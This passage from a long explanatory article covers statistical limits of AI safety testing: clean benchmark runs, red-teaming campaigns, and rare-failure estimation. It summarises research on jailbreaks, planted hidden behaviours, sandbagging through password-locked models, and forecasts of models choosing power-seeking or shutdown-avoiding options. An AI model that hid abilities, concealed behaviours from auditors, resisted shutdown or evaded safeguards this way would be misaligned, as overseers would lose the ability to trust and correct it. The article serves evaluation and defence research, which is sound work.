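| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
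| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% row again follows the rule of three. In the other rows, a model counts as safe if its rate of harm is half the unsafe rate, which makes safe and unsafe models hard to tell apart. If "safe" instead meant that the harm never occurs, these rows would need only about half as many tests. Under either definition, a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests.

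Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Of eight widely used test sets, with 250 to 2,100 items each, seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a bound for one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to reliably detect that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 in 100.

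For very rare harms, however, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other evidence. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the practical limit, and within that limit no clean result can even halve the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100,000. The advice follows from the limit, but the limit is an assumption about budgets, and a company that can run an agent millions of times may be able to exceed it.

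### One failure compared with a clean series

A single deletion disproves the claim that an agent never deletes anything, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that the agent rarely does, because an agent with a low deletion rate may still delete something occasionally.

In Kaur's comparison, one harmful answer among n has a likelihood ratio of

Λ₁ = 2 × ((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ⁻¹.

The factor of 2 appears because an unsafe model is twice as likely as a safe one to give any particular harmful answer. The other factor comes from the n − 1 clean answers, which are evidence that the model is safe. For very rare harms, Λ₁ approaches 2, while the ratio for a clean series approaches 1, so a clean series provides almost no evidence.

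When the unsafe rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of tests, a clean series divides the odds by about 1.4 and a single failure multiplies them by the same factor. That rate is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts and roughly 1 in 4,300 for 3,000 runs.

Kaur reports that at higher rates a clean series is stronger evidence than a single failure. In Kaur's example of 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 100, it is 1.4 times as strong. But at that rate an unsafe model would give about five harmful answers and a safe one between two and three, so a single harmful answer also suggests that the model is safe. With 520 prompts, a single failure both counts against the model and is weaker evidence than a clean series only at rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

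### The cost of a wrong release

How small the likelihood ratio has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

Λ₀ ≤ 1 / (L × O).

Suppose losing the database would cost the company 100 times as much as a delay, and the company starts with even odds. The ratio then has to be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean tests if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

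The starting odds matter as much as the costs. If the company has good reason for starting odds of 1 to 10, a ratio of 0.1 is enough, which takes 4,602 clean tests at a rate of 1 in 1,000. At odds of 1 to 100, the formula requires no tests. A developer who is too confident at the start can therefore justify almost any release, which is a good reason to publish the starting odds along with the test results.

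### Groups of similar tests

Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and then produce many variations of each. An agent that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well, so the variations provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tests.

The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 3,000 database runs are 120 scenarios with 25 variations each, and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 3,000 runs then count as about 880 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

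This correction is approximate. It comes from survey sampling, where it describes how grouping increases the variance of an average, but the chance of seeing no failures depends on more than the variance. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. Under that model, the clean series from these 120 groups is equivalent to about 1,480 independent runs, which bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 490. Other patterns with the same correlation give different answers. The simple correction is close to the worst case for rare failures, so it is mostly conservative.

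A more serious difficulty is that no one can estimate the correlation from a clean series, because the correlation describes how failures cluster and a clean series has none. The company has to assume a value or estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that did fail.

Reports don't always make clear what the testers counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that caused problems, between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

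### Declaring a dangerous capability absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) sets out a formal test for this. Testers choose a threshold rate p₀, run n independent trials and count the successes. They may conclude that the true success rate is below p₀ only if a model with a success rate of p₀ would be unlikely to succeed so few times. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the capability is absent. With no successes, the test reduces to the rule of three, which requires about 3,000 trials for a threshold of 1 in 1,000. With one success, the same threshold requires about 4,700.

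"Absent" here means rarer than the threshold under the conditions of the test. The model might still succeed with better tools, which can make a large difference, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's results with new scaffolding shows.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, in which testers update a likelihood ratio after each trial and stop as soon as it crosses an upper or lower limit, rather than fixing the number of trials in advance. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. The rule of three still applies, because any procedure that declares a capability absent after n clean trials will also pass a model at the threshold with probability at least (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Keeping that probability below 5% at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 clean trials. The reduction is therefore relative to larger fixed tests, such as those that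 allow for a few successes.

Testing for many capabilities at once creates more chances to declare one absent by mistake. The paper offers two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so declaring ten of them absent at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,300 clean trials for each instead of 3,000. The Simes correction considers all the results together and can be less strict.

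*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), on studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, warns that Bonferroni's correction can hide real risks. This doesn't contradict Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who start by assuming that the danger is present, so a stricter test makes it harder to declare a model safe. Researchers studying AI's effect on people usually start by assuming that there is no effect, and a stricter test then makes a danger harder to notice. For these studies, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that it does, because a small study may miss even a large effect.

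Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them. The size of the shortfall depends on the threshold one reads into each policy claim. The finding shows that the trials didn't settle whether the models have these capabilities, and it isn't evidence that they do.

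### Harms that take several steps

A small number of tests can support a stronger claim if the harm requires several steps in a fixed order. If an agent has to get through four steps and has at most a 1 in 10 chance at each, its chance of completing all four is at most 1 in 10,000. Testers can reach that figure without observing 30,000 complete attempts.

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues used this approach to test whether Google's Gemini models could spread and sustain themselves. They divided each task into milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared position before each milestone. On one task with four milestones, two models failed all 40 attempts without help.

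*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that what those 40 failures establish depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. The paper calculates from them how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

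An agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row. With a success rate of p at each milestone, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ when p is small. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, which grows with the fourth power of the number of attempts.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the limit on each step holds whatever happened in the steps before. Suppose the agent occasionally finds an administrator's password that makes all four steps easy. Its chance of success is then close to the chance of finding the password, which may be far higher than the product. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption and say that the tests don't check it. The method also doesn't help with harms that take one step, like the one at PocketOS, where a single call was enough.

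### Software for aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago, when software began to control aircraft, trains and power stations. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

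They asked what a period without failures shows to someone with no earlier opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a given time without failure has even odds of running just as long again without failure. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would need to have already observed a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

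Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these barely improves reliability, and the repair may introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli came to the same conclusion in a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. They made an exception for systems that seldom receive an input and can process it quickly. If a system gets one input a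 month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough.

Coding agents resemble the exception more than the rule, because companies can run many copies at once. At ten minutes a run, the 30 million runs needed to test for a rate of 1 in 10 million would take one copy about 570 years, but 10,000 copies could finish in three weeks. Money and the supply of tasks are bigger obstacles than time. At one dollar a run, the tests would cost 30 million dollars, and the company would need millions of sufficiently different tasks, each with a reliable check for deletions. A large AI developer might manage this for one harm and one version of a model, but it could hardly repeat it for every harm and every update. Testing for a harm a thousand times rarer would again be out of reach.

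Littlewood and Strigini also describe designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power let designers assume a failure rate no lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the company with the database can keep backups that the agent can't reach.

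### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how earlier versions behaved, how the developer built it or what someone has proved about part of it. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the test results, which in principle reduces the number of tests needed.

Littlewood and Strigini found that the reduction is often an illusion. In one of their examples, an assessor sees 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the software has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have believed before the tests that the chance was already 46%, so the tests contribute almost nothing.

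A good record with similar projects helps only a little more. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no other information should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After eight successes that is 90%, far below what a reactor or an aircraft needs. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. It is also hard to tell how similar a new version of an AI model is to the previous ones.

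The exact form of the earlier belief can also matter a great deal. Salako and Muhammad replaced the assessor with no opinion, who needed 4,602 clean uses, with a more cautious one. This assessor keeps only the first assessor's probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million and below 1 in 10,000, otherwise assumes the worst, and needs 46,861 clean uses. Their approach shows how much of a conclusion rests on unstated beliefs, but it can't supply the missing evidence. They note that earlier beliefs make very high reliability easier to establish only when those beliefs strongly influence the result.

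More clean tests can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses but suspects that the test results may be correlated. At first, clean tests raise the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. After enough of them, that confidence starts to fall, because an extremely long clean series begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the testers were missing failures. The effect relies on worst-case assumptions about the assessor's beliefs. It is a reason for caution about long runs of similar tests, but it does not justify stopping testing early.

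Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if there is a real chance that the system has no faults. If an assessor puts the probability of no faults at 70% and the probability that the tests are correlated at 10%, confidence approaches 87.5% as clean tests accumulate. Salako and Zhao think it is reasonable to assume a real chance of no faults for a simple reactor protection system, but not for a self-driving car, whose software depends on machine learning. A coding agent is like the car in this respect. A server rule that rejects the agent's delete commands outside one table is closer to the reactor system, because it is short enough for engineers to check completely.

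## What red-teaming shows when it finds nothing

Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a system misbehave. Red-teamers choose the cases they think are most likely to cause trouble, rather than sampling ordinary work. For the database agent, they might set up two servers with nearly identical names, or leave a misleading note in a file that the agent has to read.

Human red-teamers try an attack, read the response and adjust their next attempt. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model does this job by writing inputs for the target model, and a judge, usually another model, scores the responses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used automated red-teaming to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests.

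Developers also run much larger searches. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It also used human experts and outside testers, and planned to keep the automated search running after release.

### What a find proves

A single success is conclusive however long it took to find, but someone still has to check that it is genuine. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have got past the safeguards of Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the dispute shows why both sides should agree in advance on what counts as a success. This is easier for the database agent,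 because they only need to check whether the table still exists.

Finding an input that makes the agent delete data is only weak evidence against the claim that it rarely does so in ordinary work, since that input may never occur there. But an attacker who knows the input can send it every time.

### Why a failed search is ambiguous

Even a message of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, so no search covers a meaningful share of the possible inputs. A search that finds nothing is therefore informative only if the red-teamers were likely to look in the right places, and the result alone doesn't show whether they were.

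The choice of procedure can matter more than the number of attempts. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under a different procedure. Someone who sent 100 direct requests would have had about a 74% chance of getting no harmful answer.

Skilled red-teamers still succeed against the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's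 report. OpenAI fixed the attacks it knew about, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

That record would make a future failure by AISI more informative. If the same team succeeded in every earlier round and then found nothing with the same time and access, the latest fixes would be a plausible explanation. A team with no record might find nothing for many other reasons. But time and access often vary. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a connection shared with other testers that limits how many requests they can send.

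### Campaigns and prompts

Kaur uses the same likelihood ratio for a failed search as for a clean benchmark, but counts the trials differently. If an expert tries 100 inputs, choosing each based on the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial. If the expert began with a mistaken idea of where the weakness lies, all 100 inputs may share the mistake. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the calculation in their own favour by counting every input as a separate trial.

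Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Kaur expresses the result in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. That is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, which lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 1,000 answers, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence.

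Each failure is weaker evidence if the campaign succeeds almost as often against safe systems as against unsafe ones. With q₀ = 0.85, each failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, and five failures together provide 2.92 bits.

| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | Failed campaigns | Evidence | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
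| 90% | 10% | 5 | 15.85 bits | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 bits | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 bits | 1 |

A search could succeed 85% of the time against a safe system because "safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, and a system with faults can meet that standard. Red-teamers who count every slightly improper answer as a success will find one in nearly any model. Readers therefore also need the attack success rate against an acceptable model, which published results don't include. Kaur chose the figures in the table to illustrate the calculation, and they don't describe any real procedure.

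The claim that no input makes the agent issue a deleting command is stricter. If the claim is true, there is no such input to find, so q₀ is 0 and the ratio for one failed campaign is 1 − q₁. But an agent now counts as unsafe even if only one input among 10⁵⁰⁰ is bad, and nobody has grounds for putting q₁, the chance that a campaign finds a bad input in an unsafe agent, at 0.9. Red-teaming that finds nothing can therefore be good evidence that an agent lacks the kinds of fault red-teamers are good at finding, but it is very little evidence that the agent has no faults of any kind.

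### Positive controls

Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a model they know has the behaviour. The company could train ten copies of its agent to delete data, each under a different hidden condition, and mix them with ordinary copies. Red-teamers then examine every copy without knowing which ones were altered. The share of altered copies they catch is an estimate of q₁. Estimating q₀ is harder, as Kaur notes, because it requires models that testers know are acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence from a failed campaign.

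Ten copies give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the red-teamers catch nine of them, the estimate is 90%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 61%. If q₀ is 0, a failed campaign against the real agent would divide the odds by 10 at a rate of 90%, but by only about 2.5 at 61%.

The red-teamers also need the same time, tools and access for the control as for the real agent. A success rate from a three-week search is weak evidence of how well a three-day search works. And if the real agent can recognise a test and behaves better during it, the results on the control will overstate how thorough the search of the real agent was. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

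Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best of the additional tools, in which another model wrote many varied prompts.

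Even the best version missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. If the investigator never named that behaviour when examining a model without it, a failed run would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42, lowering a 50% suspicion that a model has the behaviour to about 30%. This assumption is generous, because an investigator with ten guesses could name the behaviour by luck.

Results varied widely around the averages. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified one planted behaviour, concerning animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but another, excessive deference to users, in only 17 of 64. With summaries of conversations from a separate auditing program, it identified the deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare behaviour in 37. Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models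 that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. On models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, it did hardly better with that tool than with conversation alone.

These differences limit what repetition can achieve. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of fault, and a procedure catches one kind 90% of the time and the other only 10% of the time. If an unsafe model has one of these faults, the procedure has about a 30% chance of missing it five times in a row. Using the average success rate of 50% for every run would give only 3%, but a model that passes the first run probably has the kind of fault that the procedure rarely catches. After a few runs that find nothing, a different method is usually more useful than another run of the same one.

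### Bringing out hidden abilities

Testers who want to know what a model can do face a similar problem, because a model may have an ability that it doesn't show by default. Trying to bring out such abilities is called elicitation. Deliberately hiding an ability during tests is called sandbagging.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI tested how well people can detect sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it could. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to decide which were which. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models'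 internal activity.

The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and one of the sandbagging ones, so the only model it cleared was a sandbagger. Five models are far too few to estimate a rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but in this case the team's clearing a model gave no assurance that it was harmless.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, and the team found the one it had missed. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the method often raised false alarms, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. False alarms matter much less to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because that tester can train the model and measure its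 performance regardless of why it improved.

This is encouraging for claims about capability, with some reservations. The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task, since training on other tasks didn't work. Someone also has to produce a correct demonstration, which may be impossible for an ability that no tester has. Taylor and colleagues add that full performance may be easier to restore in models with a planted password than in models that underperform without one.

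### Finding failures without learning their rate

A targeted search can find many failures without showing how often they occur in ordinary work. If red-teamers provoke 40 deletions with 1,000 carefully chosen inputs, that doesn't mean the agent has a 4% deletion rate in ordinary work, where those 40 inputs might come up every day or never. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that optimised searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by searching among the wrong kind of inputs or getting stuck on a second-best solution.

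Sampling at random from an agent's ordinary work gives an estimate of how often it fails, but this takes an enormous number of runs if failures are rare. Several statistical methods try to combine the advantages of random sampling and red-teaming by concentrating on failures while keeping track of how unlikely they were.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a modified model that fails more often and then corrects for the modification. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the modified model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. From k outputs of the modified model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

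(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the modified model produces a certain failure 10,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

Suppose the original agent fails in 1 run in 100,000 and the modified one in 1 in 10. A sample of 1,000 runs from the modified agent contains about 100 failures, give or take about 10. If each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, the estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, which is 1 in 100,000, with an error of about 10%. A sample of 1,000 runs from the original agent would have a 99% chance of containing no failures. Direct sampling would take about 10 million runs to reach the same precision.

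The 10% error is a best case, because it assumes the modification makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor. If the weights' standard deviation is three times their average, the error grows to about 31%. For an agent, each weight is a product of ratios, one for each of the model's outputs during the run, so the weights can vary enormously on long tasks.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) found that, on small models, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were better than direct sampling. They were looking for inputs that lead to a rare output, but one can also use the method with a fixed input to estimate how often a single request gets a harmful answer.

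*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of modest size on 313 harmful requests, sending each request 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 randomly sampled attempts. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

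To avoid all that sampling, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that gave the steadiest estimates. The results generally agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The comparison leaves out the rarest failures, because Angell and colleagues had nothing to compare the estimate with when a request produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples. Direct sampling is also imprecise near that limit. If a request gets 10 harmful answers in 10,000 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The model used to judge the answers sometimes misclassifies them. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't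 use it on most commercial models.

The most worrying result is that a precise estimate for one wording of a request can be almost useless for another. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first probability was far too small for them to check, but the second is large enough to confirm by direct sampling.

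### Staged sampling

If testers can't modify the model, they can approach a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's responses. They tested ten open models for two behaviors that waste computing resources, extremely long answers and endless repetition. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for long answers.

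In one test, they estimated how often Sonnet 4.6 produces at least 20,000 tokens in response to random strings of text:

1. They started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They generated 900 variations of the prompts behind those answers, rejecting any whose answer fell below 878 tokens. In the new set, the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens.
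3. Repeating the process raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens.
4. After one more round, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

Multiplying the shares gives the probability, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The test took 3,700 responses. Sampling that many directly would have produced only about one such answer. The advantage grows for rarer events. For an event with a probability of 1 in a million, the method would need six sets and 5,500 responses, whereas direct sampling would need an average of a million responses to produce the event once.

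Eshra and colleagues advertise results from as few as 200 evaluations, but only tests in which the behaviour wasn't rare ended that early. They began each test with 200 prompts and stopped there if at least a tenth of them produced the behaviour, which happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, produced it on every prompt. When the behaviour was rarer, the tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

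Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. That supports the method for moderately rare events, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer ones. They don't present their figures as failure rates in actual use. The random prompts came from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

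The stages work because answers vary in length. Deleting a database is all or nothing, so the company would need to measure how close the agent came, for example by counting how many of the steps leading to a deletion it completed. The method doesn't work for a failure that has no near misses, because there is nothing to measure before the failure happens.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues estimate failures that are too rare to appear in the test. A prompt that gets a clean answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They measure this chance for every prompt in the test, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive in use.

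The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern in extreme values. Suppose the highest chance is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and about 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the highest chance is about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000, among 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 2,400 among 100,000. Jones and colleagues use the score −log(−log p), which rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and fit the line to the ten highest scores.

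"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, meaning they understated the risk. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

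In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, because this takes only one pass through the model, but a model can express the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does.

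A tenfold error is large for most purposes, but a forecast with that error is still better than no estimate. The forecast estimates the level that 1 prompt in n exceeds. This isn't an upper limit, because among n random prompts there is about a 63% chance that at least one exceeds it.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed the sources of the method's errors and found that, with the settings Jones and colleagues used, it tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. This tendency can disappear when the failures come from a rare type of input that the test missed. If 1 prompt in 30,000 is of that type, a test of 900 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none, but 90,000 prompts in use will contain about three. The ten worst prompts in the test then all belong to the ordinary type, so the line fitted through them does not reflect the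 risk from the rare type.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The first version of the training often made models more predictable by making them worse, because a model can match a forecast that is too high by failing more often. When they blocked any change that would raise the risk on a prompt, the training improved the forecasts and reduced the worst failures.

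### Failures that the sample never reaches

All these methods count a type of failure as zero if it never enters the sample and nothing in the sample points to it. Suppose the database agent has two faults, each of which makes it delete the wrong data in 1 run in 100,000. In the first, it confuses two servers, and in the second, it reacts badly to a particular error message from the backup software. The company builds a modified agent that confuses servers in 1 run in 10 but reacts to the error message as before.

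With 1,000 runs of this agent, importance sampling will almost certainly give an estimate near 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. The calculated error will be about 10%, because it reflects only the failures in the sample. The method is still correct on average, since a failure after the error message would count in full if it turned up, but there is only about a 1% chance that the sample will include one. More runs make the wrong estimate look more precise until there are enough to find the second fault by direct sampling.

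Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model into the modified one, which guarantees that every possible output keeps some chance of appearing. This satisfies the mathematical condition for importance sampling, but a sample of practical size may still miss some types of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum note that building a modified model that covers all the places where failures occur generally requires the information the method is supposed to provide.

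Staged sampling can miss the second fault if the runs leading up to it look normal, because no early stage would select them. A forecast from the worst cases misses it if no run in the test has the error message.

When red-teamers find a fault in an unexpected place, the company can learn where else to sample. If they discover the problem with the error message, for example, the company can build a second modified agent that receives the message often, then measure how much that fault adds to the total. The company can also check an estimate with a positive control, by planting a fault with a known rate and seeing whether the estimate rises by the right amount. But this check only shows whether the estimate covers the faults that somebody thought to plant.

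## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to use

A test result describes how an agent behaves on the inputs testers chose. The company with the database cares about the inputs the agent will meet in use, which may differ. A clean result on one mix of inputs places no limit on failures in another unless a further assumption links the two.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose the agent deletes production data whenever it has to restore a backup onto a live server, and only then. If 1 in 10,000 test tasks is a restore, 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of containing none, so the agent will probably pass without a deletion. The rule of three then puts its deletion rate below 1 in 1,000. That bound is correct for the test tasks, where the true rate is 1 in 10,000. But if 1 in 10 real tasks is a restore, the agent deletes data in 1 in 10 real runs.

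Kaur states this generally. Let Q be the mix of inputs in the test, P the mix in use, and h(x) the probability that input x leads to harm. If a test on inputs drawn from Q finds no harm, that limits the average of h over Q but not over P, because all the harm could come from inputs that are very rare in Q and very common in P.

The simplest linking assumption is that no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, so P(x) ≤ c · Q(x) for every x. Then

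Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ c · Σ Q(x)h(x),

and the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 5, a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200. In the example, restores are 1,000 times as common in use, so the bound becomes 1, which rules out nothing. The assumption is itself a universal claim about inputs that the agent hasn't received yet, and one new kind of task can make it false. It also fails against attackers, who choose their own inputs.

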